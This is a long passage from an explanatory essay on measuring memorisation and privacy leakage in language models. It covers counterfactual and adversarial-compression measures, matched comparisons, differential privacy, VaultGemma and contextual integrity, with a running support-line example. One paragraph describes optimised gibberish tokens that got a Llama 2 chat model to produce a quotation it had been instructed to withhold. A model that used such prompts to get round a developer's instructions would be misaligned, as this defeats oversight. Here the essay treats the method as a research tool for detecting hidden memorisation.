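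A stricter measure of memorisation is not necessarily better for privacy. Ghosh and colleagues designed their contextual measure to detect a failure of learning, and they say that membership inference can already succeed when counterfactual memorisation begins, which is often before contextual memorisation does. In the example with a loss of 2.2, an attacker might be able to tell that the message came from the archive even though its contextual score is zero.

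### Are current estimates exaggerated?

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the usual tests, which measure only how well a model recalls its training text, greatly exaggerate memorisation. They could not retrain a model for each passage, so they used another model instead. They took 10,000 passages that Pythia 1B had reproduced from its training data and tested OLMo 1B, trained on a different collection, on them. OLMo got at least 90% of the tokens right in 52.39% of the passages, and it matched or beat Pythia in 38.52%. Many of the examples they print are trivial, such as consecutive dates or repeated "lorem ipsum".

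This is good evidence that a raw count of reproduced passages includes a lot of predictable text, but not that most of the passages counted are predictable, since Pythia did better than OLMo on the remaining 61%. The comparison may also overstate what a model can predict, because large collections of web text overlap and OLMo may have memorised some of the same passages. The examples include verses from the Acts of the Apostles, which no model could work out from the rules of English. Ghosh and colleagues partly accept this point, since they treat OLMo's accuracy as an upper limit on what prediction can explain.

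They add that the passages they examined contain no sensitive personal information. One passage includes a programmer's name and e-mail address from a software licence, though the programmer had presumably made both public.

### Comparing prompts instead of models

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining altogether. They point out that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because John Doe is a common placeholder name. They therefore count a suffix s as memorised only if it is likely after its own prefix p and much less likely after other prefixes:

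P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The tester chooses m and n. P(s) is the average probability of s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data, so the test needs only one model. The caller's phone number has a probability of 0.35 after the words that precede it. If its average probability after random prefixes is 0.0001, the ratio is 3,500. The disclaimer is about equally likely after any message, so its ratio is close to 1.

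To check the measure, Tiwari and colleagues computed it alongside counterfactual memorisation for 50 Wikipedia passages that end in a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times in the data, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Computing counterfactual memorisation required 50 retrained models. The researchers then applied the new measure to larger models from the LLaMA and OPT families. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under earlier tests did not count as memorised under the new measure. Neither did about 40% of the sequences in a benchmark of sequences that each occur only once in the training data.

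A low ratio shows that a suffix is common in the model's output, not that it is harmless. Suppose one volunteer wrote a fifth of the archive and signed each message with a private mobile number. The number is likely after a fifth of all prefixes, so its ratio is only about 5, and a tester who set n at 10 would dismiss it. The measure can also flag text that the model need not have memorised. After "1, 2, 3" and so on up to 50, a model will almost certainly continue with 51, which it would hardly ever write after a random prefix, so the ratio is enormous even though the model only needs to count. Tiwari and colleagues describe the measure as a way to audit known passages and say that it puts no limit on what an attacker could extract.

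### A prompt shorter than the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, start from the idea that if a short prompt produces a long text, the rest of the text must be stored in the model. They search for the shortest prompt x* that makes the model output a text y under greedy decoding, and compare the lengths in tokens:

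adversarial compression ratio = |y| / |x*|

The text y counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The search begins with five random tokens, and an optimiser changes them for up to 200 steps to make y more likely. If it succeeds, the search restarts with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more tokens and a higher step limit. The resulting prompts are usually gibberish.

This method can catch memorisation that a developer has covered up. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused an ordinary request for one. It still produced the quotation when they added a few optimised tokens to the request. A test that only prompts the model with the beginning of a passage would have missed the memorisation.

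However, a short prompt can also produce text that the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. A much-quoted line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", had a ratio of 1.21. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark, including "worst", "think" and "scenario", so it already supplied part of the answer. Tests for personal information face the same difficulty when the prompt contains cues to the answer.

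Cooper and colleagues found that in 11 of 16 runs, prompts that the published code marked as successful did not produce the text. They therefore relaxed the rule and accepted any prompt that gave the text an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. The counterexample is weaker as a result, because Brunson's remark passed the relaxed test and might not have passed the original.

A more basic objection is that a search could, in principle, find a three-token prompt that produces a short secret the model never saw, such as a ten-digit phone number, with a ratio above 3. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token prompts, while there are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers.

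### Comparing with passages the model never saw

Schwarzschild and colleagues did test their method on unseen text, but Cooper and colleagues object that they used random tokens and news articles, not quotations, and ran this check on different models from the ones behind their main results. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a formal test, which they call a matched comparison. It works as follows:

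1. Choose the training passages to test.
2. Choose N passages that the model never saw, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length.
3. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding rule, the score and an acceptable false-positive rate α.
4. Score the unseen passages and set the threshold at the K-th highest score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.
5. Score the training passages in the same way, and claim memorisation only for those above the threshold.

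A small case shows why this controls false positives. With nine unseen passages and α at 10%, K is 1, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. If the passage under test is also unseen and came from the same source, each of the ten passages is equally likely to score highest, so the tested passage exceeds the threshold only one time in ten. In general, the chance of a false positive is at most K/(N + 1), however the scores are distributed. With 5,000 unseen passages and α at 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score and the limit is 5/5,001.

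This method assumes that the unseen passages are a fair match for the training passages. If they are inherently harder to predict, the threshold will be too low and the tester will make more false claims of memorisation than the limit allows. Sometimes no match exists, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, so a tester has to use other detective fiction and report that.

The comparison passages must also be unseen, and Cooper and colleagues count a near-copy of training text as seen. Including seen passages by mistake makes the test too cautious. In their main experiment, 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia passages treated as unseen contained older text. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation because models sometimes complete passages they never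 saw. Cooper and colleagues reply that these researchers had not removed near-copies from the text they treated as unseen.

The limit also holds only on average across possible sets of unseen passages. With 5,000 passages and α at 0.1%, the true false-positive rate exceeds the limit for 44% of such sets, though it stays below 0.18% for 95% of them. The limit applies to one passage at a time, so a tester who checked 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false claims.

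The support-line operator is in a better position than most testers because it can hold back a random share of the archive before fine-tuning. It would be best to hold back everything from a random set of callers, since people who call more than once often repeat themselves.

### What the comparison found on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They ran the greedy prefix test with 50-token prefixes and suffixes of either 10 or 50 tokens. The floor in the table is the false-positive rate that the unseen passages support.

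| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the shorter suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the measured rate of 7.54%. Someone who tested only training passages would have attributed that whole rate to memorisation. For the longer suffixes, the floor is based on a single unseen passage, which turned out to contain older text, so the true floor is probably lower.

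Cooper and colleagues scored each suffix by the probability the model gave it, rather than by whether the model reproduced it, which let them set a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes, because the model gave some unseen suffixes a probability close to 1, and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. The model reproduces long suffixes less often, but its memorisation of them is easier to prove. After subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the model had memorised 1.06% of the 10-token suffixes and 2.64% of the 50-token ones.

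Despite this result, a phone number of only about ten tokens can still be tested, because ten random digits are nearly impossible to guess, whereas ten tokens of Wikipedia may be the end of a familiar phrase. If the operator compares the caller's message with unseen messages that also contain phone numbers, the model will give the unseen numbers probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁰. The caller's number, at 0.35, is far above any threshold based on them.

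### Memorised text that is out of reach

To study single books, Cooper and colleagues paired each book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer one by the same author. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* they used *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. They scored every 50-token stretch of both books given the preceding 50 tokens, removed quotations of older text from the newer book, and used the newer book's highest remaining score as the threshold. This version has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping stretches of one book are not independent draws from a population.

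The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, and stretches above it covered 68.5% of the book. Stretches just above the threshold are weak evidence of memorisation, since testing one more unseen book might have raised the threshold. But when Cooper and colleagues raised it a hundred-thousandfold, stretches above it still covered 55.6% of the book. They also found that 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* was above its own threshold, but almost none of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* was, although that book was also in the training data.

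Much of this text is unlikely to appear in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if up to five token edits were allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as extractably memorised only if it clears the threshold of a matched comparison and is nearly certain to be output within a realistic number of attempts. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the extraction procedure. A more systematic search, which took about as much computation as 20 random samples, recovered a further 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

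### Private text that is easy to predict

All these measures help to establish where a text came from, but not whether it is private. *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, passes the strictest of them even though it is a published novel.

Private text can also have a low counterfactual memorisation score. Suppose Alice tells Bob in confidence that she is getting a divorce, and his reply mentions custody. Any competent model that has seen the reply can guess the divorce. Models trained without Alice's message would therefore predict the word "divorce" almost as well as models trained with it, so her message would score low. But a synthetic message that mentions the divorce beside her name does her the same harm whether the model remembered it or guessed it.

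One reasonable argument for discounting predictable text is that if a model would have written the same words without someone's message, deleting the message would not have protected that person, and the words are no evidence of what the message said. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that sensitive information tends to be rare and hard to predict, so measures that discount predictable text should be better at finding it. The phone number is hard to predict, and so, probably, is the rare diagnosis if the model repeats the age, the town and the illness together, but the divorce can be inferred from Bob's reply. An operator can use these measures to find out what the model learned from particular messages, but should not take a low score to mean that the text is safe to publish.

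### When a passage fails the test

A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorised. Cooper and colleagues stress that their test limits false positives but gives no information about false negatives. Their result for *Killer Instinct*, for example, shows only that one method found almost no memorised text in one model.

Their Wikipedia estimates suggest that a strict threshold can miss most memorised passages. With 50-token suffixes and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they estimated that OLMo 2 32B had memorised 2.64% of the passages. The estimate rose to about 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and to about 18% at 10%. These estimates already exclude the expected false positives, so most of the memorised passages that the looser tests could detect had scored below the strict threshold.

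Cooper and colleagues recommend low false-positive rates because researchers in this field consider a false claim of memorisation worse than a missed one. That makes sense for a scientific paper or a lawsuit. For the support-line operator, a miss is worse, because a missed phone number could expose a caller, while a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to read. For a check before publication, a threshold that wrongly flags one unseen message in ten may be better than one that flags one in a thousand.

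## Privacy as a limit on the influence of one record

A model can pass a memorisation test and still leak, because the test covers only the passages and prompts the tester tried. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any one record can change the result of training. The limit follows from the training procedure, so it does not depend on testing for leaks.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making synthetic data, describes this limit on one record's influence as a worst-case guarantee. It holds against an attacker who has every other record in the dataset, plenty of computing power and outside sources to compare, and against attacks nobody has invented yet. Because the limit applies to every record regardless of content, the support-line operator doesn't need to know which messages contain secrets. A model that rephrases the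 rare diagnosis passes every test for copying, but the limit covers the rephrased version too.

The guarantee also applies to anything later computed from the result, provided the computation doesn't use the original data again. If the operator trains a model with differential privacy and publishes 10,000 messages it generates, readers can search those messages, combine them with other data or train new models on them without weakening the protection.

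### A limit on what an attacker can infer

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. If ε and δ were both 0, the record would have no effect. A larger ε lets the record change probabilities by a larger factor, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed that factor. People usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε below 10 reasonable and an ε below 1 strong.

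The definition puts a direct limit on membership inference. Let S contain every model that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability of S is the true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the training data and the false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With δ at 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, an ε of 2 limits the true positive rate to 7.389 × 1%, or about 7.4%. At an ε of 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and this formula allows more than 100%, so a second limit takes over. It comes from applying the definition to the answer "non-member":

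TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

That gives 1 − 0.99/2,981, or about 99.97%. The two limits together also cap the AUC, at e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ is 0.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.881 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.982 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

An ε of 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, but it still gives useful protection against extraction. A model trained without the caller's message has a one in ten billion chance of producing the phone number in a single attempt. Training on the message can multiply that chance by at most 2,981, to about three in ten million, and add at most δ. A typical δ for 10,000 messages is about 1 in 25,000, so δ makes up nearly all of the maximum chance. Without differential privacy, the model in the running example produced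 the number about one time in three after the right prompt.

### The Gaussian version

The usual training method adds noise drawn from a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution. Researchers can describe its protection with a single number, μ. Imagine two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on μ. Someone draws one number from one of the curves, and the attacker has to say which curve it came from. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting a record is at least as hard as this. In symbols,

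TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the first curve that lies below x.

When μ is 1.35, the attacker can put the threshold halfway between the centres, at 0.675. A quarter of the first curve and three quarters of the second lie above that point, so the attacker correctly identifies 75% of members and wrongly labels 25% of non-members as members. At a false positive rate of 1%, the highest possible true positive rate is about 16%.

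The same guarantee looks much weaker when expressed as an ε and a δ. With δ at 0.00001, a μ of 1.35 corresponds to an ε of about 6.2, and that ε and δ alone would allow a true positive rate of 99.8% at the same false positive rate. A large ε may therefore partly reflect how the guarantee is summarised.

### How private training works

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts a text better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and adjusts the weights accordingly. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, changes the procedure as follows:

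1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record and clip it, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size B.
4. Adjust the weights and add the privacy cost of the step to a running account.

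Steps 2 and 3 amount to

average gradient = (1/B) × (Σ g / max(1, ‖g‖/C) + noise)

Suppose the maximum length C is 1. A message with the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A message with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it stays unchanged. An unusual message, such as one with an unpredictable phone number, tends to have a long gradient, and clipping stops it from changing the weights more than other messages can. The noise then obscures its remaining influence.

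Accounting is needed because the model uses the data many times. In the simplest account, the costs add up, so 1,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 each give a total of 10. A sharper result, which Ponomareva and colleagues include in their guide, bounds the total for k steps by

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

With an extra allowance δ′ of 0.00001, the total ε for the same 1,000 steps is about 1.6. Choosing each batch at random lowers the total further, because a record has no influence on a step that leaves it out.

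The program adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch means less noise per record, and private training works best with very large batches. It is also slow, because the program has to compute a separate gradient for every record.

### What private pretraining costs

Google has used this method for a whole pretraining run. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with one billion weights, which at its release was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same data as Gemma 2, one of its ordinary models, in 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

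The usual alternative is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues object that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, although people may assume that a "private" model protects all of its training data. The support-line operator could protect the archive by fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy, but the published messages might still contain something from the web pages used in pretraining.

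In a prefix test on about a million training samples, VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately, while all the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some. But it was also a much weaker model than Gemma 3, a recent ordinary model of the same size. These are its scores on four standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
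| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress. No successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used it as the privately pretrained model for their comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and had another model check each claim. In articles on artificial intelligence, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% of Gemma 3's. In science articles, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%.

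Some loss of facts is intended, since differential privacy should hide a fact found in only one record. However, Ramesh and colleagues found that when private models had failed to learn a fact, they spread probability over more possible next words and often wrote something false instead of leaving the fact out. Someone studying the support line's synthetic messages could therefore read about a form of help that the line never offered.

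Private training can also stop a model from learning facts that recur often. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented statements about fictional places for 15 passes. Without privacy, the model learned statements that occurred once per pass. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that occurred 60 times per pass. The experiment had only five statements at each frequency, so it doesn't show how often a fact must recur in a large corpus for a privately trained model to learn it.

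### What counts as one record

The guarantee protects one record, so what it covers depends on how the operator defines a record. A record could be a token, a sentence, a sequence of fixed length, a document or everything one person wrote. A token-level guarantee would protect only a single digit of the phone number, which wouldn't help the caller. A message-level guarantee protects the number if it appears in only one message. If the caller leaves it in ten messages, the operator needs a user-level guarantee, which treats all of one person's messages as a single record.

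Larger units protect more but make training harder. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting units at least as large as a user where possible, and say that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. The support line has only 10,000 messages, from even fewer callers. User-level protection usually applies to an account, so someone who texts from two phones may count as two users.

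A guarantee for one record still gives a weaker guarantee for several. Suppose a secret appears in three records, and imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so the three together can change it by

e^ε × e^ε × e^ε = e^(3ε)

Under group privacy, if the guarantee for one record is ε, the guarantee for a secret spread over three records is 3ε, with a larger δ if δ is not zero. With ε = 2, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the upper limit on an attacker's true positive rate rises from 7.4% for one record to about 99.75% for three.

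Group privacy also weakens VaultGemma's guarantee for repeated text, because its ε of 2 applies to a single sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. The group limit for a passage in seven sequences is an ε of 14, which rules out almost nothing. A document longer than 1,024 tokens also spans several sequences, so a name that recurs throughout it has less protection than a name that appears in only one sequence. The real risk may be much lower than these limits, but the guarantee doesn't establish that.

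### Secrets that belong to several people

Brown and colleagues argue that no definition of a record solves the problem for language, because people write about each other. They found an e-mail in which an Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. If a record is everything one person wrote, the number belongs to the employee's record, and his wife may have no record. A secret also does not become less private when more people know it. About 300 reporters discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publication. A guarantee of ε for each reporter's record would have weakened to 300ε for the whole group, which is too weak to be useful.

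Alice's divorce raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Three messages reveal it: hers to Bob, his reply about custody, and his message telling Charlie. If each record is one message, the privacy guarantee for the secret is 3ε. If each record contains everything one person wrote, the guarantee is 2ε, because Bob wrote two of the three messages.

The theorem remains correct in all these cases, as Brown and colleagues accept. It guarantees that the result will be nearly the same whether or not a person's own record is in the data, so it protects that person about as well as withholding the record would. If Alice had never texted the line, Bob could still have told Charlie about the divorce, and the model could still have learned of it. The guarantee also doesn't cover general patterns. If the archive shows that most callers from one town are worried about debt, a reader can guess the same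 about a caller from that town who isn't in the archive.

This limited promise has practical value. Each caller can decide whether to allow the use of their messages, knowing that the decision will make little difference to what the model reveals about them. The operator can also keep the promise without judging what is secret. Brown and colleagues would prefer a "secret-level" guarantee, under which removing any one secret, wherever it appeared, would barely change the model. But someone would then have to find every mention of each secret, which differential privacy avoids. Their objection is still a good reason not to equate differential privacy with privacy in general.

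Ponomareva and colleagues answer part of the objection with the example of a family in which several members discuss a relative's illness. If the illness comes up in five people's data, group privacy still gives some protection, though less than for information that only one person shared. How useful this protection is depends on ε. The ε for a group of five records is 0.5 if the ε for a single record is 0.1, and 40 if it is 8.

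Another partial answer is to assign one message to several people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines user-level privacy for such data and studies how to choose a training set in which each person is associated with only a limited number of examples. On the support line, Bob's reply would then count as Alice's message as well as his own. But Alice neither sent nor received his message to Charlie, so her protection would not cover it unless someone recognised that it was about her.

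### Protecting only the sensitive sentences

Since noise makes the whole model worse, some researchers add it only where they expect a secret. In *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Dinh and Fioretto (2023) train a detector to recognise sentences that could lead to a secret, including rephrased ones. They use DP-SGD for the sentences it flags and ordinary training for the rest.

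The sensitive sentences that the detector misses weaken the guarantee, because the model trains on them without any protection. In the theorem, δ has to be larger than the share of sensitive sentences missed. If the detector misses 2%, δ is above 0.02, which is 500 times the typical value for an archive of 10,000 messages.

Dinh and Fioretto tested the method on small models by planting a three-digit bank code in the training data. When they ranked all possible codes by probability, the planted one came between 80th and 200th under their method and in the top 50 under ordinary DP-SGD. An earlier selective method, which looks for secrets in fixed formats, left it in the top five. These results probably overstate how well the new method works, because its detector was trained on sentences with the same wording as the planted one. Surprisingly, adding noise to fewer sentences hid the code better,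 and two small datasets are not enough to establish why.

On the support line, a detector could easily find phone numbers, but it would have to recognise that a question about custody reveals a divorce in order to protect that fact. Selective protection therefore works best for secrets that an operator could also find and delete before training.

### Why measured leakage differs from ε

Membership inference tests the guarantee directly, because differential privacy limits exactly what the attack measures. Rearranging the first limit above gives

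ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack correctly identifies 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, the true ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. With enough test records to rule out luck, that result would refute a claim that ε was 2, while a failed attack would be much weaker evidence that the claim was true.

Measured leakage is often far below the formal limit, partly because the limit must hold for the worst possible data and attacker. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) reports an experiment with privately trained image classifiers in which even the 500 most memorised images had an average memorisation score well below the limit implied by ε.

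Models trained with the same ε can also memorise very different amounts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models many times with the same guarantee but different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps. They kept only the models that had learned the task well. One dataset consisted of invented author profiles, and they tested whether the models could give each author's genre. At an ε of 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had memorised little about them.

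More steps, larger batches and higher learning rates all increased memorisation, and the learning rate had the strongest effect. Practitioners raise these same settings to improve a private model. Hu and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't test one model, find it safe and then approve every model with the same or a smaller ε.

Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a maximum for leakage. The theorem's ε also applies to a single record. The dataset with the widest variation contained paraphrases that expanded it to four times its original size, so each genre probably appeared in at least four records, and the group limit for a genre would then be an ε of 32 or more. A standard privacy audit didn't predict the differences either, as its estimates of the real ε had a correlation of only −0.13 with measured memorisation.

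The stated ε can also be too low. Hu and colleagues calculated ε as if each batch were an independent random draw, but trained on shuffled data, as is common practice. They acknowledge that this can understate the privacy loss. They also left out the privacy loss from trying many settings on the private data.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on privately fine-tuned versions of Pythia 1B. In the strong attack, the attacker trained a second model in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. In the simple attack, the attacker compared the fine-tuned model only with the original Pythia. The figures are AUCs averaged over four fine-tuning methods, and the last row gives the formal cap for δ = 0.

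| Attack and fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, data similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Strong, data unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Simple, data similar to the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Simple, data unlike the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Formal cap | 1.00 | 0.9997 | 0.525 |

At an ε of 8, private training greatly reduced the success of both attacks, even though the formal limit allows almost perfect attacks. An attacker who could train a similar model still had a clear advantage. Marek and colleagues also conclude that data similar to the pretraining data is at greater risk. Their averages support this, but the gap is small, and it reversed when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

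The strong attack's results of 0.61 and 0.64 at an ε of 0.1 are well above the cap of 0.525, so leakage from individual records alone can't explain them. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on a collection of books, the AUC even rose slightly as ε fell from 8 to 0.1. The test may have included systematic differences between members and non-members, or the training may not have delivered the stated guarantee. Reporting the best result from a range of attack settings may also have raised the figures. Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for practical protection, but these results only weakly support such a strict threshold.

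For pretraining data, membership inference is an even less reliable measure of privacy. Marek and colleagues note that the size of the datasets and models limits its use. Each record has little influence on a model trained on it only once, which is consistent with the modest results Hayes and colleagues got after one pass. The strongest attacks also require training further models for comparison, which takes a lot of compute. An attack can also have a low AUC even when the model has seriously memorised a few texts.

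Different attacks can also rank the same risks differently. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026), in *The Model’s Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical texts in four languages. Given five words of a text, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct passages and the English one fewer than 1,000. Yet membership inference worked best in English, with an AUC of 0.569, compared with 0.553 in Italian. Each language had its own base model, and the two attacks targeted different types of model, so language may not explain these differences. Even so, the operator should not treat a poor membership inference result as evidence that extraction will fail.

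### Differential privacy on the support line

The phone number gets the full guarantee because it appears in only one message, and the operator doesn't have to find it first. With a small ε, an attacker can learn little about whether the message was in the archive. Even with an ε of 8, an attacker has almost no chance of extracting ten unpredictable digits if δ is small.

The rare diagnosis gets the same protection if the caller mentioned it in only one message. The limit covers the combination of age, town and illness, however the model words it. If the caller described the illness in several messages, the operator needs user-level protection. A synthetic message could still match the patient by chance, but the guarantee limits how much the patient's own message can raise the probability of a match.

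The disclaimer gets no useful protection, because it appears in all 10,000 messages and removing any one of them makes no difference. A privately trained model may reproduce it word for word without breaking the guarantee, and this harms nobody.

Alice's divorce gets the weakest protection of the three secrets. At an ε of 2 per message, the three messages about it have a group limit of 6, which allows an attacker to detect them almost every time. User-level protection lowers the limit to 4, but it only guarantees that publishing the synthetic messages will reveal about as much as if Alice had never contacted the line, and in that case Bob's message to Charlie would still be in the archive.

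## Privacy as information staying in its proper context

Differential privacy protects the news of Alice's divorce poorly because several messages mention it. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information (*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, 2019). Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who passes the news to whom and on what terms, not on how many messages mention it. Nissenbaum first published the theory in 2004 to explain what people felt they were losing to databases and digital networks.

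Under this definition, people who share information lose no privacy if the flow is appropriate. Tenants, for instance, tell building owners about their finances, and clients expect lawyers to disclose their qualifications. Nissenbaum argues that people who talk of trading privacy for security or convenience usually assume that privacy means secrecy.

### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum sees society as a set of contexts, such as health care, education and family life. Each has its own roles, activities and purposes, and its own norms about information. Some of these norms are laws, but many are unwritten, such as the norm that a good friend doesn't reveal the details of your troubled marriage.

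To compare a flow with a norm, an analyst has to specify five parameters:

- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender is the person or organisation that passes it on.
- The recipient is whoever gets it.
- The information type is the kind of fact involved, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary.
- The transmission principle is the condition on which the information flows, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent", "required by law" or "for sale".

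People count in their roles. If Alice had reached Charlie instead of Bob, the flow would have been the same, because both are volunteers.

Suppose the support line's norms allow a volunteer to brief a colleague in confidence when that colleague is taking over a caller's case. The table starts with such a briefing and changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter changed | The flow | Likely verdict |
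|---|---|---|
| None | Bob tells Charlie, who is taking over the case, that Alice is getting a divorce | Appropriate |
| Recipient | Bob tells Alice's employer | Breach |
| Transmission principle | Bob tells Charlie as gossip, free to repeat | Breach |
| Information type | Bob tells Charlie how Alice votes | Breach, since Charlie doesn't need it to help her |
| Subject | Bob tells Charlie that he himself is getting a divorce | Appropriate, since it is Bob's own news |
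| Sender | Alice's lawyer tells Charlie | Breach, unless Alice agreed |

"Bob told Charlie about the divorce" could describe either the first row or the third. Nissenbaum therefore insists on specifying all five parameters, and cites surveys in which incomplete descriptions were ambiguous.

The comparison can also reveal a change that people have overlooked. People in a street can normally see who is looking at them, but they cannot see who is watching through a camera. Defenders of street cameras overlook this difference when they say that anyone passing by could see the same things. Similarly, a court record that moves from a courthouse to the web contains the same words but reaches very different readers.

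A synthetic message that reveals Alice's divorce changes three parameters: the sender is now the operator, the recipient is anyone with an internet connection, and the information is no longer confidential.

Training can breach a norm even if the model never reveals anything. Callers write to volunteers to get help, so giving the archive to an outside company that builds models is already a new flow. Brown and colleagues consider that sharing any data from texts to a crisis counsellor would violate privacy. Neither a copying test nor differential privacy would detect this breach, because both concern what comes out of training. If the operator trains the model in-house, however, the data may have a new use but no new recipient. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth parameter, "use", which her collaborator Anupam Datta proposed.

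### When a norm deserves to be kept

Breaching an established norm counts against an information flow but doesn't prove it wrong, since some new flows are beneficial and some old norms are bad. Nissenbaum therefore adds a test of legitimacy, which considers the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that a privacy norm is legitimate to the extent that it supports those purposes and values.

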